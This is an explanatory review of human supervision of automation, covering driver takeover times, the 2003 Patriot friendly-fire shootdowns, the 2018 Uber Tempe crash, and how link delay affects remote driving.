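Researchers have studied takeover most closely in cars. In conditional automation (SAE level 3), the car drives itself and the driver may do something else, but must resume control on request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel.

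A review of 100 articles includes an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so the lower figure does not mean that ordinary people react faster outside a simulator. In one experiment, the average for young drivers with no other task rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

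The average takeover time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give, because a minority of drivers take much longer. Wang and Zhou cite a study in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. For ships, Rødseth and Wennersberg require that the automation be able to predict events further ahead than the operator's *maximum* response time, which is much harder than exceeding the average. In the Delft experiment, a car travelling at 100 km/h issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach a crash ahead. That is more than twice the usual average takeover time, but it would be too short for the slowest drivers if they took as long in an emergency. Most would respond faster, since urgency generally shortens takeover times. However, Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may ignore a very early request because it can look like a false alarm.

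A driver who takes over quickly from the automation may still handle the car poorly. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tried to predict both the speed and quality of takeovers from drivers' mental states in a simulator. Good situation awareness was associated with faster responses, especially reflexive ones. Spare mental capacity was more closely related to how well drivers handled the car after taking over.

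### Takeovers on real roads

Level 2 systems steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and the driver often has to decide when to take over. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary use. They analysed 6,206 in which the car was keeping to its lane or following another vehicle, and excluded those that led into turns, lane changes and stops at red lights. When drivers braked or steered, they usually began before the automation switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

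The main measure of safety was time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and travelling 5 metres per second faster has a time-to-collision of six seconds. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time-to-collision in the next five seconds was shorter than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

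The mathematics explains why the margin can keep shrinking after the driver has started to brake. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, then time-to-collision starts to rise only when

*b* > *c*² / *s*.

For the car in the example, this is 25/30, or about 0.8 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. If the driver takes over with a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, it is 10 metres per second squared, about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. A small delay in taking over can therefore make emergency braking necessary.

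Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the takeovers in which a gap was closing took more than about two seconds to resolve, and a quarter took more than five, so a car is not safe as soon as the driver has control. These figures do not show that automation made the drivers worse at braking, because Wang and Zhou did not compare the takeovers with similar moments in manual driving. Drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and braking takes time to have an effect whoever was driving before.

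They also reviewed 749 of the most dangerous takeovers and classed 323 as rapid approaches to a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those, the system's data did not match the video. The data omitted a vehicle that was plainly in the way, included it late, or gave the wrong position or speed for it. The recordings do not show which component was at fault, but a driver in that situation could not have counted on a warning.

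### When the machine gives no warning

In a silent failure, the software misses or misjudges a hazard without prompting the driver to take over, as happened in the fatal Uber crash of 2018. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers through six silent failures each in a moving simulator. The hazards included a pedestrian crossing against a red light and another stepping out from behind a parked car. Drivers did not take over in about 14.5% of the events. They did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first.

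Drivers might miss more failures outside the laboratory. These participants had practised on a silent failure beforehand and then met six in one session. In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), where an automated car headed for a side collision with a motorcycle, the instructions stated that the system was still in development and could cause collisions. Such studies need to give this warning for ethical and practical reasons, but it makes participants more suspicious than ordinary drivers, who are rarely warned just before a drive. A simulator also poses no real danger, which could make people less careful, so it is hard to guess how far the laboratory results differ from everyday driving.

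The kind of hazard seems to matter at least as much as the driver's state. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), the hazard was the main influence on how drivers took over. They responded quickly and consistently to a crash scene in the road ahead, while their manoeuvres around moving pedestrians were longer and more variable. A single takeover time for a given system would not show this difference.

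### Do levels of automation predict performance at work?

Designers would like to know how much automation is too much. Many experiments suggest a trade-off, in which more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and less able to cope when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a version of this known as the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

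The best-known objection comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They were responding to a position paper by David Kaber, Endsley's co-author, which opened a special issue of a human-factors journal, as EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports. Much of the support for the lumberjack effect comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of these used participants other than students. They set out the results of those four beside an experiment of their own with licensed nuclear operators:

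| Participants | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Better routine performance |
| Military personnel, working outside their expertise | Worse routine performance |
| Active-duty military personnel | None on routine performance or situation awareness |
| Air-traffic controllers | None on any of six measures |
| Nuclear operators | None on routine performance or workload; better situation awareness |

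The last result is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning think the problem is the concept of levels of automation. In a real workplace, automation is a collection of devices that people switch on and off in different combinations. They quote a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had based policies on a simple hierarchy of levels. After using these policies, several of the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody did.

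Kaber's defense of levels of automation, as his critics report it, is moderate. He accepts that experiments conflict and that the predictions are imprecise. He wants more detailed models, tested in more realistic work, and is open to including teamwork and trust. Until something better exists, he would keep the levels because they are handy and the best that researchers can offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a tool that predicts badly isn't handy, and that more detail won't fix a faulty concept.

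Jamieson and Skraaning published their nuclear experiment in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

Both sides seem to be partly right. The lumberjack effect is mainly a claim about what happens when automation fails, and of the five studies in the table, only the one with air-traffic controllers has results for manual work after the automation stopped. It found no effect, but one null result is weak evidence, so the predicted harm is largely untested on professionals. This still supports Jamieson and Skraaning on the practical question, because designers cannot yet predict from the level of automation how experts will perform. It gives no reason to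 think that experts are immune to the out-of-the-loop problem, since the crews in the Detroit crash and the Pacific incident were also professionals.

### Keeping the person involved

The obvious remedy is to automate less of the task, or different parts of it. Kaber and Endsley recommend intermediate levels of automation that keep both the person and the computer active. Their results support leaving the planning to the person and letting the computer carry out the plan. This is a reasonable starting point for a new design, but the results came from students moving boxes on a screen, so a designer should test it on the real task.

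Another approach is to alternate between manual and automatic control. In one experiment that Cabrall and colleagues review, people monitored the automation better after a period of manual control. In another, which switched every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, people performed better with shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the experimenters warned that very short cycles were disruptive. Regular manual practice is also the only one of these remedies that deals directly with loss of skill, but during practice people give up whatever the automation does better.

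A light, structured mental task could also keep drivers alert. *When Context Dominates* suggests that drivers who only watch may be less consistently ready than drivers with such a task. That would contradict the usual assumption that an idle driver is the best prepared. But a secondary task can also take attention from the road, and the idea needs testing over long drives before anyone builds it into a car.

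In shared control, the driver keeps steering rather than only watching, while the car adds force to the wheel to suggest a better path. One simulator study that Cabrall and colleagues cite found that this improved safety and made steering steadier. The designer Donald Norman has suggested going further and making a car feel loose and wobbly while the software keeps it under precise control. This might well keep the driver alert, but it would also give the driver false information about the car, which seems unwise in a safety system.

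Carmakers have relied more on checking whether the driver is engaged. When Cabrall and colleagues compared seven level 2 systems from around 2017, most inferred engagement from the steering, and only one used a camera to watch the driver. Tesla's system at that time showed a visual message and started beeping about 15 seconds later. At 100 km/h, a car covers more than 400 metres in that time. Hands on the wheel are also weak evidence of attention, because a person can hold a wheel while thinking about something else.

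### Better displays

If supervisors lose track because they can't see what the machine is doing, showing them more should help. Teaching slides published by NASA describe such transparency as a way to reduce the greater problems that come with more automation. The evidence that it helps is encouraging but mixed.

Wang and colleagues tested displays projected onto the driver's view of the road. One drew coloured boxes round the objects the software had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the software had missed. Another drew the car's planned path, and a third combined the two. Compared with no display, the boxes raised drivers' ratings of their situation awareness by 0.6 points, where the overall average was about 5 out of 7. The combined display raised awareness ratings less than the boxes alone, but raised trust the most.

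None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, although a further analysis suggested that they helped indirectly by making drivers more aware. The rise in trust is a little worrying because the software was failing in every event, and a display that increases trust in a faulty system could make overtrust worse.

Another kind of display conveys the controller's commands to the supervisor. A driver who turns the wheel feels the command before the car responds, whereas a supervisor usually sees only the response, even when sitting at the machine. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) tested whether conveying these commands would help supervisors work out what a controller was trying to do.

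A human operator, standing in for the automation, used a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets, occasionally switching between them. Ten participants had to identify the current target. In one condition they saw only the cursor and targets. In another they could also see a second joystick copying the operator's movements, and in the third they rested a hand on that joystick to feel the movements.

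The joystick set the cursor's speed, so it moved before the cursor had travelled far. If *r* is the position of the target, *y* the position of the cursor and *u* the joystick command, an operator who pushes the stick in proportion to the remaining distance is following

*u* = *K*(*r* − *y*), and so *r* = *y* + *u*/*K*.

Someone who knows *u* as well as *y* can work out how far the cursor still has to go, instead of having to assume that it is already at the target. When Gilbert and colleagues simulated this with a realistic reaction delay, knowing *u* as well cut the error in estimating the target's position by about 30%.

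| Access to the command | Time on the correct target | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
| By sight | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| By touch | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

The only statistically significant difference in accuracy was between touch and sight. Touch worked better than a second thing to look at, which some participants found distracting, but the experiment does not show that it was better than no extra information. The operator also steered less accurately when the joysticks were linked, which may have hidden some of the benefit of touch. Each trial lasted only 90 seconds, so it is unclear whether feeling the controls would keep a bored supervisor alert.

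### Removing the watching role

The most drastic solution is to stop asking people to watch. Banks and colleagues studied videos of drivers using Tesla's Autopilot on public roads and saw signs of complacency and overtrust. They proposed that a person should either be driving or not driving, with nothing in between. Cabrall and colleagues found that fewer than about 5% of the influential studies they surveyed recommended avoiding the supervisory role. That low share may reflect the researchers' starting point more than the merits of the idea, since people asked how to improve supervision seldom suggest eliminating it.

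Under conditional automation, the driver no longer has to watch the road but must still take over when the car requests it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need to take over at that moment, and add a buffer. A driver absorbed in a film would get more warning than one looking at the road. This fits the evidence on variation between drivers much better than a fixed number of seconds does. But the car has to predict trouble early enough to give the warning, and the scheme fails completely in a silent failure, because the car does not detect the problem and so gives no warning.

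A car that can bring itself to a safe stop does not need a driver to take over quickly, but it must still recognise when to stop. Despite the faults of the role, a watching driver catches some of the mistakes that the machine does not recognise. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers took over in about six out of seven silent failures. If drivers on the road did equally well, removing them would let through about seven times as many such failures, unless the software also made them about one-seventh as often. The true factor may be smaller, because attentive drivers in a simulator probably do better than drivers on the road. But whoever removes the watching role should first know how often the watcher was useful. Crash counts alone are not enough to measure this, because they leave out the mistakes that drivers caught.

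## Two accidents with operators on the spot

Laboratory experiments leave open how much harm the out-of-the-loop problem does in real work. Two accident investigations help answer this because they concern trained people who were close to the machine. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car accident better separates functional distance from physical distance, since the operator could see the road through the windscreen, while the Patriot crews sat near their launchers but saw aircraft only as symbols on a screen.

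### The Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of missile launchers and a control station. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a station crew of three, in which an officer and an assistant supervise the software and the third person handles communications. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

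John Hawley, the Army psychologist who led the report on air-defence crews, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

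Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower in the sky, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely. Hawley's early studies found its software too "brittle" for this, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to direct each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but according to Hawley the Army came home overconfident in the system.

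### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe") system, which should reply automatically to a coded signal. They got no answer and fired, killing both men on board.

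The crew, not the machine, decided to launch. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but the term here means that the battery was working largely cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore lacked the wider airspace picture that might have shown them the track was friendly.

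The crew's approval seems to have added very little to the software's classification. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the software's criteria, so the crew were partly repeating its test when they checked for a reply. That test was unreliable because the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew had no warning of, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The other criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of just those Iraq was likely to have.

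The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, since the software would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found that the crew had fired within the rules and without negligence, in what *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) calls "perceived self-defense."

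Being near the launcher did not help the crew identify an aircraft almost 18,000 feet up in the dark. They depended on the radar, the software and the radio, much as a distant operator would. A crew doing every step by hand might also have fired on the same symbol, so the Tornado accident is only moderate evidence against automation itself.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before each launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode without firing, but only the launchers' standby status prevented an automatic launch.

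On 2 April, a US Navy F-18 was on a bombing mission near Karbala in central Iraq, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. Hawley reports that electromagnetic interference had caused the Patriot system to display a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to find its target as it got close. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker picked up the F-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

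This was a case of mode confusion. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have readied the launchers. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it in the rush. A clear warning that any launcher made ready would fire at once might have helped more than extra vigilance. The director was at headquarters, giving orders to batteries elsewhere, so this accident also involved some physical distance.

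An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and based on hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the military investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary did not identify the procedures, so it is hard to tell how far the finding undermines Hawley's defence of the crews.

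### Training, trust and command climate

Hawley had warned the Army about this kind of accident in 1992, in the first draft of what became *The Human Side of Automation*. The Army nevertheless assigned less experienced crews to Patriot after the 1991 war and gave them less training. The training relied on rote drills, which prepared soldiers to carry out procedures but not to question an ambiguous track. Commanders encouraged the belief that the system was reliable. In 2004 the general in charge of air-defence training asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

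Hawley concludes from this that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. The crew may have the authority to refuse a launch, but they need to know when the software is likely to be wrong and have time to find out whether it is. Without that knowledge and time, a formal requirement for human control may ensure little more than an operator's presence. The Tornado accident fits this description, because the battery's crew approved the launch but had neither the training nor the information to make approval a real check.

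The crews' trust was also easy to understand. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days. Patriot shot down two friendly jets, or about one for every 20,500 flights, which sounds like a very low error rate. But what matters to a crew about to fire is how often a supposed missile is really a friendly aircraft. If *p* is the chance of shooting down a friendly flight by mistake, *F* the number of friendly flights and *M* the number of enemy missiles engaged, then the share of engagements that hit friends is

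*pF* / (*pF* + *M*).

In 2003 this was 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%. With 900 enemy missiles and the same error rate, it would have been about 0.2%. The Board's task force therefore thought that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq, and it recommended giving operators more control.

### What the Army changed

The first change came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so this more or less took Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

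The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. Instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers these changes useful but insufficient. Training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new software, crews continued to make similar mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script.

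Interviews by Drzymala and colleagues with 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators suggest that training remained a problem. The soldiers ranked eight difficulties of supervisory control by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average, 6.9. Poor awareness of what the system was doing and would do next averaged 4.3, and accepting its recommendations uncritically averaged only 3.0.

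These are opinions from a small group, but they support Hawley's emphasis on expertise. The low score for uncritical acceptance is less reassuring than it looks, because the system's technical specialists worried about this problem more than other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people may need to know the system well to see the danger.

### Other causes of the shootdowns

The Defense Science Board's task force named two failings besides the automatic protocol. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the air-defence systems did not share their data well enough. Either failing could have misled a crew at any level of automation. A working IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado's misclassification, so it is hard to argue that the operators' role was the main cause of that accident. The argument is stronger for the F-18, where a false track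 led to a launch because the director misunderstood the automation.

*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the causes of military accidents in the way armed forces buy and develop software. One of its examples is the opposite kind of Patriot failure. In 1991, a battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators blamed a software timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the system ran. More alert operators probably could not have corrected this. Hawley also criticises military procurement for often testing designs too late to change them, so the explanation in *Machine Failing* mostly complements his account of the crews.

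### The crash in Tempe

In the Uber accident, it is much clearer what the operator could have seen. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 70 km/h on a lit road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

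| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane |
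| 1.5 | The software classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and holds off emergency braking |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds as the software starts a plan to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The driver turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h and killed her. The sensors had detected her early enough, but the software could not predict her path because it discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. It also did not treat crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian. Uber's safety drivers routinely met people who did this, and their training covered it.

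### Why the car did not brake

Uber had designed the software to wait one second before any emergency braking, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software was to check the hazard or the driver was to take over, but the driver got no alert when the second began. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gently, without trying to make the impact less severe.

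Removing the one-second wait alone would probably not have saved the pedestrian, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. Starting with no braking, a car under that limit can slow by at most 2.5*t*² metres per second in *t* seconds. In 1.2 seconds that is 3.6 metres per second, or 13 km/h, so the car would still have hit her at more than 55 km/h. The software needed to predict the collision earlier or brake much more sharply.

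The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, which favours its product, but in closed-track tests by a British test centre, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflicts between the systems and left Volvo's on.

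### What the safety driver was doing

The driver streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradict this.

She could evidently respond when the car alerted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But the system gave no warning of the fatal error until the last fifth of a second before the crash, so she had to be watching already to catch it in time.

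The NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Because drivers seldom look outside their lane on a bend, it started its analysis where the car came out of a curve, 74 metres and 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that braking as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. That limit seems cautious, because at the measured braking rate the car needed about 21 metres to stop, which left 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, to react. That is still not much time to notice a person in dark clothes at night without a warning, but it is far more than the one second this driver had after she looked up.

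### Complacency, misconduct and the company

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of complacency about automation. This is plausible, but she placed the phone before setting off and the show was already playing, so she broke the rules deliberately rather than gradually losing attention. Automation still made a breach on this scale possible, since nobody could steer by hand through city traffic while looking down for a third of the time. She had also completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, which gave her some reason to expect another uneventful trip.

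Uber had removed or neglected several safeguards against such behaviour. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second operator, who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave this task to the driver, along with a simpler tablet, partly to run more cars. A second operator might have spotted the pedestrian, and would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television unnoticed.

Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. Uber's self-driving division also had no safety department or formal safety plan, and had given the duties of safety manager to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

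The NTSB listed these failures as contributing causes, along with weak state oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. The organisational failures matter because Uber knew its experimental software would make mistakes and relied on the driver to catch them. It expected her to stay alert alone for hours but had little means of checking whether she did.

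When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also removed the braking delay and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. The new software would have prevented this accident even with the same distracted driver, but the cameras and the second person also offer some protection against undiscovered software faults.

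## What happens when the operator is somewhere else

Someone who continuously steers a machine from another place is fully in the control loop, so they don't face the problems of monitoring automation. Remote driving and remote flying therefore show the effects of physical distance alone.

### Missing sensations

A driver on board feels the car slow down as a push against the seat belt and adjusts the pedal accordingly, but a remote driver has to judge the braking from the picture. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) followed 25 trainees who were learning to drive cars around Las Vegas from a control room belonging to Vay, a car-sharing company that employs Hans. Safety drivers in the cars intervened 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, or about once every 78 km. The main mistakes were braking late for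 signs and reacting slowly to other road users. In a survey of 19 remote drivers, 11 named braking as a challenge, mostly because they could not feel it and found distance and speed hard to judge.

Few of these mistakes were dangerous. In 104 of the 183 cases, the worst likely result was a minor traffic violation or another road user having to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre. Takeovers became much rarer over the first 400 km and then levelled off, so people can evidently learn to manage without feeling the brakes. But Hans and Adamy had no comparison group learning the same cars from the driver's seat, so it is unclear how much of the early trouble came from missing sensations and how much from an unfamiliar electric car. The trainees also drove only in daylight, without rain, on streets with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less.

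Drivers judge speed partly from tyre noise, wind, vibration and the movement of scenery in their peripheral vision. A remote driver who lacks these cues can enter a curve too fast. In a quarter of the sharp steering events that Hans and Adamy recorded, the driver had entered a curve at 12 mph or more and then had to correct the steering.

In an ordinary car, the driver can feel the front tyres start to slide because the steering wheel pushes back less against the hands. If the remote driver's wheel does not reproduce this force, the first sign of a skid may be the picture starting to swing.

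Drivers often hear a siren before they see the ambulance, so a remote driver without sound will notice it later. Vay relays street noise through microphones on the car, but some remote drivers elsewhere have complained of driving "deaf". Most links have no substitute for smell, so an operator learns of an overheating brake or a fuel leak only if the designers fitted a sensor for that fault, or when something else goes wrong.

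Remote operators also see less well, even with good cameras. A flat picture gives both eyes the same image, and moving the head does not make near objects shift against far ones. Drivers therefore misjudge gaps and stop short of a line or beyond it. The edges of the view may also be missing. *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with six people who had operated a 40-tonne truck remotely. Their three screens covered about 180 degrees, but they still found the view somewhat limited. Their two main requests were a wider view and some feeling of the truck's motion.

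Ship handling relies on the sense of motion even more than driving does. In rough seas, officers often switch off the autopilot and steer by hand because they can feel how the hull is meeting the waves. An officer ashore sees the horizon tilt and can read the angle of roll from an instrument, but may not notice that the bow has begun to slam into the waves, and so may keep up a speed that damages the ship or its cargo. This evidence comes largely from accounts of how officers work, so it gives good reason to expect errors but does not show how common they would be.

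### How far a car travels during a delay

With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a remote driver at 50 km/h who reacts as fast as a driver on board will start braking about 4.2 metres later, roughly the length of the car.

This can matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose a driver on board brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and stops just short of a pedestrian. The remote driver still needs another 4.2 metres to stop at that point, and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h.

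The mobile network causes only part of the delay. The camera, video compression, screen and car also add to it. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) cites city driving tests in which the delay from a 4G network averaged 82 milliseconds. In a Munich research system, also on 4G, video took 150 to 200 milliseconds to get from the camera lens to the operator's screen.

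*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a car that took up to 750 ms to respond to steering commands, mainly because of its steering system, so a faster network would have helped very little. The experimenters considered the car safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, it travels 4.2 metres in 750 ms, as far as it would travel in 300 ms at 50 km/h.

### Why delay makes steering unstable

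Delay also causes trouble when there is no emergency. The crossover model, which the engineer Duane McRuer and colleagues developed in the 1960s from experiments with pilots, describes how people correct an error that they can see, such as a car's drift from the centre of its lane. People adapt to the machine, working a sluggish one harder and a responsive one more gently. As a result, the person and the machine together tend to follow one simple rule:

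rate of correction = *ω* × (the error *τ* seconds ago).

The crossover frequency, *ω* (omega), measures how vigorously the operator responds, in radians per second. If *ω* is 3, an error of 10 centimetres leads to a correction of 30 centimetres a second. The total delay, *τ* (tau), is the time in seconds between an error and the response to it. It includes the operator's reaction time and the delay of the link.

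An error under this kind of control tends to swing from side to side, and a correction has to arrive at the right point in the swing. If it comes half a cycle late, it pushes the machine further off course. Engineers express this timing as an angle, in which a full cycle is 360 degrees, or 2π radians, and half a cycle is π. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop could take before its corrections began to feed the swing. A quarter of a cycle (π/2) is lost even without any delay, because a correction takes time to build up into a change of position. That leaves π/2, and the delay uses up a further *ωτ*:

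phase margin = π/2 − *ωτ*.

A driver on board might have an *ω* of 3 radians per second and a *τ* of 0.2 seconds. Then *ωτ* is 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees, and the margin is about 56 degrees. A link that adds 0.3 seconds raises *τ* to 0.5 seconds and cuts the margin to about 4 degrees. The car would swing from side to side about every two seconds, and the swings would die out slowly. If *τ* rose above about 0.52 seconds, the swings would grow.

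The driver can compensate for the delay by responding more gently. Lowering *ω* to 1.2 brings the margin back to 56 degrees, but the driver corrects each error at two-fifths of the former rate, so the car takes longer to return to its lane after a gust of wind. Driving more slowly also helps, because the car drifts less far during each delay.

The model describes only the correction of errors, with a constant delay. A driver who sees a bend coming can start to turn early, so the model probably overstates the difficulty of following a clear road. Its main prediction still fits the behavior of remote drivers, who tend to drive more slowly than people on board, stray further from the middle of the lane, and reverse the steering more often. The instability can also arise without a human driver. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026),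 an automatic controller that used a camera to keep a vehicle in its lane also did worse as the delay grew.

### How much delay people can tolerate

Published limits on delay vary widely. According to *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025), some researchers consider anything above 170 ms harmful, others accept 250 or 300 ms, and a few allow 500 ms for simple tasks at low speed. They agree more that continuous driving becomes impossible above about 700 ms.

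Jernberg and Andersson drew on three simulator experiments with 114 people and delays of 74 to 289 ms. The participants drove through a town and along country roads, and met hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. The experimenters did not tell 88 of them that the delay changed between laps, and only three of those 88 mentioned a delay. Others noticed nothing, or blamed tiredness, stiff brakes or sensitive steering. Their driving hardly changed, although participants in two of the experiments felt less in control at 289 ms.

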